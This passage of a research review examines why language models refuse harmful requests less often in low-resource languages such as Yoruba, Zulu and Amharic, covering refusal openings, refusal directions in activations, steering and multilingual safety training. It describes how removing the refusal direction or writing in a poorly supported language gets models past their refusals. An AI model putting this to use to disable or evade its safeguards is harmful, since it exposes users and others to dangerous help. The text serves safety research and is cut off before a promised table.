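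Llama also complied most often with harmful Yoruba requests, followed by Qwen and then Gemma. This order would fit the idea that a model without a Yoruba opening has trouble refusing in Yoruba, but with only three models the evidence is only suggestive. Gemma may instead know more Yoruba, as it seemed to know more Somali in Dahir's test. A model can also refuse a Yoruba request in English, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sometimes does with requests in other languages. The missing opening therefore does harm only if the model's tendency to answer in Yoruba is stronger than its tendency to refuse in English.

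Wang and colleagues turned these lists into a score for the first token of an answer:

refusal score = log (total probability of the refusal tokens) − log (total probability of all other tokens).

The score is positive when the refusal tokens together have more than half the probability. It is crude, since "I" and "Ich" can also begin a helpful answer. But comparing it across languages, before and after English-only safety training, would show fairly directly whether the training had made only the English refusal openings more likely.

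One of their other results is hard to explain by an English phrase alone. They computed a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless English prompts, chosen for its effect on refusal. Adding it to Gemma's activations cut compliance with harmful requests from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, and to zero in most other languages. Their classifier read English translations, though, so it counted an English refusal of a Yoruba request the same as a refusal in Yoruba.

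Refusals also open differently across languages. Vij and colleagues report that in the joint government test, English refusals began with "I cannot do ...", while Farsi ones began with an explanation. A model that begins a refusal with an explanation is not relying on a stock opening. The judge model missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the beginning, so studies that use such a judge may undercount them.

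### Evidence on the language of the answer

If refusal depends on the opening of the answer, changing only the answer's language should change how often a model refuses. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested this on legitimate court work, including translation. With the content and input held fixed, the language the model had to write in strongly affected its behaviour.

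OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused least when writing English and most when writing Italian, the opposite of what one would expect if it had mainly learned to open with the English words "I cannot". Writing the instruction in the language of the source text instead of the target language multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for a Llama model and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. These were refusals of legitimate work, so harmful requests might show a different pattern.

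In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined the internals of Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that reasons in writing before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends every token through a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. For English and each of five Indian languages, they identified the ten experts in each layer whose use best tracked whether a request was harmful. In a middle layer, each Indian language shared five to seven of its ten experts with English. In the last layer, where the model selects its next word, each shared at most two, about as many as expected by chance.

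The separation between languages in the last layer seems to be specific to the signal for harm. It doesn't seem to arise just because that layer has to choose words in a particular language, since the experts that tracked the type of harm still overlapped across languages about three times as much as expected by chance. Kompella and Mahajan suggest the separation as a possible reason why refusal can fail in one language alone. The evidence is only correlational, though they found a similar pattern in a Qwen model.

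Other findings about Sarvam-30B fit less well with the idea that the first few tokens determine whether a model refuses. When Kompella and Mahajan applied a single push towards recognising harm in a middle layer, the effect faded before it reached the output. When they repeated the push at every token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. Refusal in this model seems to build up as it writes. They did not test this in a second reasoning model.

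Sarvam-30B also reasons almost entirely in Latin letters, apparently in English, even when the request is in Hindi or Tamil, yet it still has a language gap. A fixed decision word, like the one in Ma and colleagues' method, may therefore not be enough to close the gap. The word would be the same in every language, so the model wouldn't need a Zulu opening to express its decision. But the model would still have to reach the right decision about a Zulu request and stick to it in the Zulu reply.

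### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured the per-token divergence separately by language, so the link between shallow alignment and the language gap is an inference. Researchers could measure this divergence in any open model that has a public base version. They would need the same harmful requests and answers in English and Zulu. They would also need harmless requests and answers in both languages as a baseline, because general chat training may also have changed the openings of English answers more than Zulu ones.

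Models usually decide whether to refuse in the first sentences, as *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes, so the comparison could cover only those sentences. It should cover the same amount of meaning in each language, such as the first clause, rather than the same number of tokens. If safety training had mainly taught an English opening, the divergence on harmful requests would be high at the start of English answers and close to the harmless baseline at the start of Zulu answers.

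The refusal-phrase test would be worth repeating in Zulu. A base model that has read little Zulu might not continue with a refusal after "Ngiyaxolisa", because it has seen few Zulu refusals to imitate. In that case, adding Zulu openings to the safety data wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to teach the rest of the refusal too.

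## Whether models recognise harm in languages where they fail to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Zulu, it may have missed the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. If models do detect the harm, a small correction might make them refuse without teaching them more Zulu.

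### Measuring harm as a direction

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer gives every token a new list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. The last token's list reflects the whole request and determines how the answer starts.

To find the harmfulness direction, researchers average these lists over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. Write h(x) for the list at the end of prompt x, μ₁ for the harmful average and μ₀ for the harmless one. Then

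v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀| and s(x) = h(x) · v,

where the bars mean length, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The direction v has length 1, and s(x) is the prompt's harmfulness score.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with a harmless average of (1, 2) and a harmful average of (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmless prompt scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the average harmful prompt scores 7.2. Adding (4, −3) to a prompt's activations moves them 5 units but doesn't change the score, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Changing a prompt's language could in principle do the same, changing the activations a lot without changing the harm score.

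A difference in scores doesn't prove that the model uses the direction. The harmful prompts might also be longer, or more often about chemistry. To test for cause, researchers change the activations along v while the model is running, leave everything else alone, and count refusals. In the example, removing the direction from the average harmful prompt means subtracting 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which brings its score to zero. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the average harmless prompt turns it into the average harmful one. If refusals of harmful requests vanish after the removal, and refusals of harmless requests appear after the addition, then later layers must be using what lies along v. (A push in a random direction serves as a control, since any large disturbance might change a model's behaviour.)

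In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely lost the ability to refuse when the direction was removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. When researchers choose a direction for its effect on refusal, as they did here, they call it the refusal direction.

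However, detecting harm and refusing are separate steps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each. Pushing along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. Refusal itself may have more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds, such as refusing for safety and refusing because a request is too vague. Pushing along any of them had similar effects on behaviour, though, so treating refusal as a single direction is a usable simplification.

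### One direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless English prompts and removed it while models read requests in 14 languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language where the models had been refusing. They then extracted separate directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Removing any one of these raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language the models had handled safely, including English.

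This is hard to reconcile with a refusal mechanism that exists only for English, because a direction found with Thai prompts should not disable English refusals unless both languages use the same mechanism. English wording could still help trigger that mechanism. The experiment removes the refusal signal regardless of what produced it, so it doesn't show which features of the request mattered.

If the mechanism is shared across languages, models must refuse less in some of them for another reason. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to poor separation, meaning that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to prompts of its own kind and b its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged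 over all prompts. It is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones.

English had the highest silhouette score in all three models for which Wang and colleagues report it. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.496, compared with 0.218 in German and 0.227 in Chinese. But the score alone doesn't predict refusal. Yoruba scored 0.317, well above German, although Llama complied with 83% of the harmful Yoruba requests and under 4% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's high score to its prompts forming unusually compact groups.

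Another result from Wang and colleagues fits their explanation better. The harmful prompts that models answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones they refused. When the researchers shifted the answered prompts towards the refused ones, the models refused nearly all of them.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in this work. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B.

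| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here separation and refusal are correlated, at least roughly. Belarusian behaves much like English. Adding the English direction cut compliance in Belarusian to 1%, and removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%. Adding the English direction cut compliance only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

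Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were much less effective. Removing the Bashkir direction hardly affected English refusals, and it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, the opposite of the expected effect. Ivanova concludes that directions from such poorly protected languages don't reliably change refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The Tajik prompts evidently captured part of the refusal mechanism that the languages share.

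The weak directions may also reflect the method more than the languages. Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova followed, discards harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse. In a language where the model complies about 90% of the time, the remaining prompts could be few or unusual. The alignment between directions also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to it, but the two were more closely aligned at around layers 35 to 40.

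Belarusian shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian, a well-resourced language, which might explain the Belarusian result. But Tajik is similarly close to Persian, apart from its Cyrillic script, and that didn't help. The machine translations add further uncertainty, because Ivanova checked them through Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than as a native speaker, and was least confident about the Bashkir.

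### How every score can fall below the threshold

Refusal can fail for reasons other than poor separation. In the following invented example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5 for harmfulness.

| Language | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Zulu | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0 of 3 |

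A common measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Here the AUC is 1 in both languages, yet the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in Zulu. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 for Zulu would fix the problem completely.

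The size of the signal, measured as the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts, is 5 in English and 3 in Zulu, so the signal in Zulu is 60% as large.

The angle between the two languages' directions is different again. Suppose the full Zulu difference between harmful and harmless prompts consists of the 3 units along the English direction and another 4 units at right angles to it. Its length is then 5, and the cosine of the angle is 3/5, or 0.6, which means an angle of about 53 degrees. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) The directions look far apart, although the English one still separates the Zulu prompts perfectly. In general,

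share of the English signal kept = cosine × (length of the other language's difference / length of the English difference).

The silhouette score can also be low when the AUC is perfect, because it uses every dimension of the activations. For example, suppose two harmful prompts both score 7 and two harmless ones both score 2. In each pair, one prompt is about chemistry and the other about banking, which puts them 20 units apart in another dimension. The AUC is 1, but the silhouette score is −0.36, because each prompt is closer on average to the prompts of the other kind than to the other prompt of its own kind. Two studies of the same activations can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "separation" if one uses the AUC and the other uses the silhouette score.

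### Recognised, but too weakly

Aziz and colleagues argue that low-resource languages are often in the same position as Zulu in the example. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages each made up over 1% of the archive, seven made up between 0.1% and 1%, and six made up less (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). On average, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the top group, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the bottom group. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the bottom group.

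Aziz and colleagues built a single direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it in a middle layer cut refusals in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. The direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other 13 languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them, including some where the model usually failed to refuse. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on it, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to maximise refusals.

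If the threshold is the problem, a few examples in the new language should reset it. One or two harmful prompts and as many harmless ones were often enough to noticeably improve a classifier that used the high-resource direction. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well.

Aziz and colleagues then used a similar classifier to control the model. This classifier made one decision per prompt and used ten directions from the high-resource languages instead of one. The system added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a prompt as harmful and removed it otherwise. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

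| Model | Unmodified | Classifier from high-resource data | With 64 examples in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the extra examples, the models' average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and by about three points for harmless ones. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions barely changed. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes similar gains in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba using only English activations, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. It also identifies conditions under which adding the English direction had little effect or backfired.

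The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of them occurred because the classifier had labelled a harmful prompt as harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had labelled the prompt correctly and the system had added the direction. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier correctly labelled 84% of the harmful prompts, but 52% of all the harmful prompts still got no refusal after the system added the direction.

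A threshold that is too high for Amharic probably can't explain those failures, because Aziz and colleagues chose the size of the push to move scores towards those of harmful prompts in high-resource languages. The model may lack a reliable way to start a refusal in Amharic, or it may write Amharic so badly that its refusals are unrecognisable. Aziz and colleagues told their judge model to count garbled answers as non-refusals unless they were clearly refusals, so some of the 52% could be nonsense rather than harmful help.

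### Harm, or only the topic?

This argument depends on the direction measuring harm. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as requests for recipes or summaries. A model could tell these prompts from requests about bombs by topic alone.

Balani and Panda (2026) tested this objection in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it, unchanged, to nine other languages. In one version, the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. In the other, both the harmful and the harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless questions closely resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUC for some of the languages.

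| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, everyday harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, look-alikes | Aya-Expanse-8B, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

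The near-perfect separation reappeared when harmful prompts were compared with everyday harmless ones. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, separation remained strong in French, Vietnamese and Arabic but fell sharply in Telugu and Swahili, and in Amharic the classifier performed close to chance. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688 with the everyday prompts, compared with 0.534 with the look-alikes, so the easier test offers cues unrelated to harm.

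Poor translation could also explain the drop in AUC. To check, Balani and Panda translated every prompt back into English and measured the overlap with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, yet the drop for Telugu was five to ten times as large as for the other two. This check isn't conclusive, because XSTest relies heavily on double meanings. A Telugu version of "kill a Python process" could use a verb that applies only to living things, which would make the question alarming, and still translate back into exactly the same English.

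Ifebi and colleagues provide a partial check because they made their harmless prompts by replacing the harmful phrases in harmful prompts, a method that depends less on wordplay. They trained a separate classifier for each language. In most languages, including Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on, but in Yoruba and Zulu it fell almost to chance in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues had found harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts clearly separable, but their harmless prompts were everyday ones. Both results with closely matched prompts therefore suggest that the signal for harm itself breaks down in the languages these models know least.

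Swahili looks like an intermediate case. Qwen almost never refused Ifebi and colleagues' harmful Swahili requests, although a classifier could still detect the harm from its activations. But the classifier was trained on Swahili, and the model may not be able to use the information it detects. Ifebi and colleagues also found that the directions for harm in the lowest-resource languages were about 85 to 90 degrees from the English ones, compared with 40 to 65 degrees in high-resource languages. Some of this separation is probably noise, since two classifiers trained on different English prompts wouldn't line up exactly either.

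*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a more direct test of understanding, in which models had to summarise in English the goal of a harmful request and label its intent. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. Most of the evidence on harmfulness directions comes from models of about this size.

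A model might fail this test and still detect that a request is about explosives. That would explain how a small model can separate bomb requests from recipes in Amharic almost perfectly, yet do little better than chance when the harmless requests sound dangerous. If models detect only the topic, resetting thresholds would also be less useful. Aziz and colleagues measured over-refusal on Alpaca prompts too, so their corrected models might refuse many harmless Amharic questions that sound dangerous.

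The argument that models recognise harm without acting on it is probably strongest for languages they read well. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 57% of Aziz and colleagues' harmful requests in Japanese and 51% in Korean, compared with 93% in English. Balani and Panda did not test Llama or either of these languages, but if Japanese and Korean are like Arabic and Vietnamese, Llama recognises most of the harm it fails to refuse.

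### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reach a much bleaker conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, had native speakers correct the translations, and wrote a second version of each question that sounded natural in the local culture. They used the quantity defined above to calculate how much of the English signal remained in each language. The table shows the percentages for the literal translations.

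| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%. It kept 27%, which is the cosine (0.46) multiplied by the length of the Swahili difference relative to the English one (about 0.59).

A negative figure means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. This result contradicts Aziz and colleagues, who found that harmful prompts scored higher in Swahili and Amharic in the same versions of Llama and Qwen. The languages can't explain the contradiction, and the choice of layer can't easily explain it for Qwen, since one team used layer 15 and the other layer 16.

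The most likely reason is the choice of safe prompts. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues used a different collection for nearly every language, including safety prompts for English and parallel English and Twi texts for Twi. Their measured difference between "harmful" and "safe" therefore also includes differences in subject and style between the harmful and safe collections, and these vary between English and Twi. There is no reason to expect them to match, so they would pull the cosine towards zero even in a model that recognised harm perfectly.

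The same design affects their comparison of literal and culturally adapted prompts. The directions for the two versions were almost identical, with cosines of 0.95 or more, which they take as a sign that the models represent both similarly. But both directions were calculated by subtracting the same safe average, so a large difference between the collections would make the directions similar even if the models represented the two versions differently.

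Their reading of the outputs also doesn't clearly show that the models understood. They cite Mistral's response to a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods as evidence of understanding without refusal. The response began with a promise to find a buyer, followed by the start of a list whose first entry was just the word for "goods". The comment printed with the example calls the model's understanding limited, which seems more accurate.

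### A model built for Indian languages

Kompella and Mahajan avoided most of these problems in their study of Sarvam-30B. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, in English and the five Indian languages.

In the middle of the network, Sarvam-30B largely discards the language of the prompt. A classifier could identify the language from the activations 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90. But the English difference vector was longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. By the formula above, the Indian languages kept roughly 53–60% of the English signal.

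Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the language gap in this model isn't a failure to detect harm. Their results support a milder claim. The model detects harm in Hindi and Tamil in nearly the same direction as in English, but the signal is at least a third weaker by their own measure, and a classifier for harm was about seven points less accurate. This is close to the invented Zulu example, where the harmful prompts kept 60% of the signal and all fell below the threshold.

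They also found that detecting harm is separate from writing a refusal. The difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction in every layer, and it was largest in the last layers. Yet repeatedly pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction restored 65% of the missing refusals, while a random push of the same size restored only about 13%. The later layers must therefore convert the harmfulness signal into a refusal signal, and this conversion can fail even when the model has detected the harm.

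Some of the loss of refusals seems to happen in the model's last layer. Halving the output of one component there that normally works against refusal made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. It refused only one of 35 harmless requests, and its ability to predict ordinary text got slightly worse. The change involved no training on Hindi or Tamil, so the model must already have been able to produce at least some of the missing refusals.

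### The role of the safety data

These measurements suggest that recognising harm depends on how well the model knows the language. In Hindi, Arabic or Belarusian, the signal for harm is recognisably the same as in English, and refusal fails mainly because the signal is too small or doesn't carry through to the answer. In Amharic, Yoruba or Zulu, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters often seem to detect little more than the topic. Larger models probably have less trouble. In the test that asked models to summarise harmful requests, the groups of larger models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% of the goals in the same four lower-resource languages, depending on the group and the language.

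These studies don't show what English-heavy safety data contributed, because they all used finished chat models. Pretraining alone could have produced the weaker Hindi signal, because the model has read less Hindi than English. Safety training could also have strengthened the signal mostly for English prompts, or set a threshold that only English prompts reliably reach. As with the word-level tests, comparing a model before and after English-only safety training would help. If the Hindi signal was already 60% as large as the English one before the training, the safety data didn't create the difference, though it may have set a threshold that the Hindi signal is too weak to reach. If the two signals started out equal and only the English one grew, the English data would be the cause.

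## Experiments that vary the languages in the safety data

The most direct way to test how much English-heavy safety data contributes to the language gap is to train copies of one model on safety data in different languages and give every copy the same test. If refusals learned from English examples depend on English wording, a copy trained only on English should still answer harmful requests in Polish or Hausa, and adding refusals in those languages to its training data should make it refuse them.

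Changing the languages in the safety data tends to change its size and quality too. A set in twelve languages is usually twelve times as big as its English part, and machine translations are often worse than the originals. Many experiments also start from a model that a company has already trained to refuse, so the new training may restore that earlier behavior instead of teaching refusal for the first time.

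### English data against toxic text

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reduced toxic output across languages by training models only on English data. They used DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and an inoffensive continuation of the same text. They then gave six models about 1,000 provocative prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

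They also worked out how the English training carried over to other languages in mGPT. A neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and makes certain tokens more likely. Using English prompts, they found that 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons promoted toxic words and were active before toxic continuations. Some promoted words with the same meaning in many languages. Turning down all 36 by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the English training, the same neurons were less active in every language.

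The training carried over best to languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by taking 200 prompts in each language and checking how often the English prompt with the closest activations was the correct translation. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

However, a model passes this test if it avoids insults and threats for the next 20 tokens. It doesn't have to infer what a user wants or refuse in the user's language. In one published example, the trained mGPT continues a threat in the style of a news report. Polite instructions for building a bomb would also score as non-toxic. Li and colleagues themselves distinguish their result from earlier findings that training against harmful requests transfers poorly.

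### Translated safety data and Llama 2

One of those earlier findings came from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They translated English safety examples into four high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian), then trained Llama 2 7B on English and the nine translations together. The model had only been pretrained, so it had no earlier refusals to restore.

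The harmful rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the total number of harmful and harmless answers, excluding irrelevant ones. The table gives this rate and the share of relevant answers, both in percent. The high-resource languages include English.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
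| Supervised fine-tuning, ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, ten languages | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

(The paper prints larger reductions for the high-resource languages, such as 23.0 points for supervised fine-tuning. Those figures seem to start from the low-resource baseline of 80.4% by mistake.)

The gap between the two groups of languages grew from 3 points before training to 13 after supervised fine-tuning on balanced data. Shen and colleagues conclude that imbalanced safety data can't be the cause, and they blame the shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages.

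The failure of reinforcement learning supports them. It relied on a second model that was trained on translated comparisons to score good answers above bad ones. This model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, and guessing would get 50%. The rewards for answers in Hausa or Kamba were therefore close to random, and training on random rewards doesn't teach a model when to refuse.

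Another of their experiments is less convincing than they suggest. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 trained on additional multilingual text, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra training therefore didn't narrow the gap between the two groups, though they present the lower rate in low-resource languages as evidence that more such text helps.

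The choice of measure also matters a lot here, because the harmful rate in low-resource languages describes only about a quarter of the answers. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough harmful-answer rate over all requests. For low-resource languages it was about 20% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, and for high-resource ones it fell from about 26% to 22%. By the same calculation, Meta's chat version gave harmful answers to about 32% of requests in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, which reverses the gap. The training examples also came from a small translation program, which may have written poor Kamba. So the experiment shows that safety training did little for languages that Llama 2 could barely use, but it is weaker evidence about languages that a model understands.

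Read this way, the two results don't conflict much, since both teams found that training carries over between languages the model knows well. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages, because their toxicity classifier doesn't support any. When Shen and colleagues trained on one high-resource language at a time, other high-resource languages also benefited.

A third study from that year, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), varied the proportion of safety examples in the training data, though it is sometimes cited as a comparison of language mixes. It trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, using sets in which safety examples made up none, 15% or all of the data. With the 15% set, harmful answers fell by 54.7% after preference tuning and by 56.6% after supervised fine-tuning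 alone, relative to the original model. Safety data in six languages evidently reduced harmful answers in those languages, but the study had no English-only set to show how much English data would have achieved alone.

### Four language mixes in twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compares different mixes of languages in the safety data. It introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, with 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests per language. A language model wrote the requests separately in each language from a shared list of crimes and writing styles, so the topics match, but the requests aren't translations of each other. Each training example pairs a refusal, as the preferred answer, with an answer that tries to help.

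The researchers started with versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters from which others had removed the refusal direction. They then trained these models with DPO on four mixes of languages. The table gives harmful-answer rates in percent. The six languages the researchers classify as lower-resource are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, six lower-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, six lower-resource |
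|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.38 | 58.99 | 67.93 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 5.12 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 2.86 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52 | 5.98 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Meta's original chat model | – | 10.25 | 18.49 | 3.01 | 4.42 |

The researchers conclude that English-only training is insufficient and that the balanced data gave the lowest rates at both sizes. The table supports this only for the 70B model. At 8B, the balanced mix had the highest average of the four, and English-only training did better. Two toxicity tests of the 8B models are consistent with the table. English-only training did best on one and practically tied with the balanced mix on the other.

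English-only training also achieved most of the reduction in harmful answers that any mix did. It removed about 96% of them in the 8B model and 92% in the 70B model. The main exceptions were Slovenian and Slovak in the 70B model, where 19.8% and 13.5% of requests still got harmful answers. The balanced mix reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

It isn't clear that the additional languages caused the improvement. The balanced set has 12 times as many examples as the English one, and since every run went through its data three times, the balanced run also had 12 times as much training. At 70B, the average rate falls with each increase in size across the four mixes. Another 31,779 English examples might have helped Slovenian as well.

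The balanced mix and the mix that leaves out English are nearly the same size, since English makes up only a twelfth of the balanced data. Without English, the average rate was higher at 70B (2.01%, up from 0.47%) but lower at 8B (2.13%, down from 3.52%), so the results are not consistent evidence that English helps. The 70B result also depends heavily on Polish, where the rate rose from 0.55% to 8.25% although both mixes contained the same Polish examples. If each figure comes from a single training run, as seems likely, differences of a few points between mixes could be chance.

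Some of the reference figures are uncertain too. The paper gives the harmful-answer rate of Meta's 8B chat model in Polish as 2.25% in one table and 13.21% in another.

#### Restoring refusals or teaching them

Removing the refusal direction leaves most of a model's knowledge intact, probably including its ability to recognise a harmful request. Meta had also trained the original models to refuse. All six "high-resource" languages in RefusEU are among the eight that Meta officially supports in Llama 3.1, so Meta's own data in those languages may account for some of the refusals. A few thousand English examples might be enough to restore a refusal mechanism that already worked in many languages. Teaching a model to refuse for the first time could be much harder, as it was with Llama 2.

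At 8B, English-only training seems to have done more than restore the original model's safety. The trained model gave harmful answers to 3.29% of requests in the six lower-resource languages, compared with 18.49% for Meta's original. In Latvian, the rates were 6.2% and 34.6%. The training may only have made the model more ready to refuse.

That readiness could extend to harmless requests, because the training data contains none. The researchers tested harmless tasks, but they scored only knowledge and writing quality, not refusals. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed. The writing scores are harder to trust, because the 8B model trained without English has identical scores for fluency and correctness in all six high-resource languages, which looks like a copying error.

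### One training language at a time

The researchers also trained 12 copies of the 8B model on one language each, using 2,889 examples every time. Because the datasets are the same size, this is a fairer test of language than the four mixes. The last column in the table gives each copy's average over the 11 languages it wasn't trained on. All figures are harmful-answer rates in percent.

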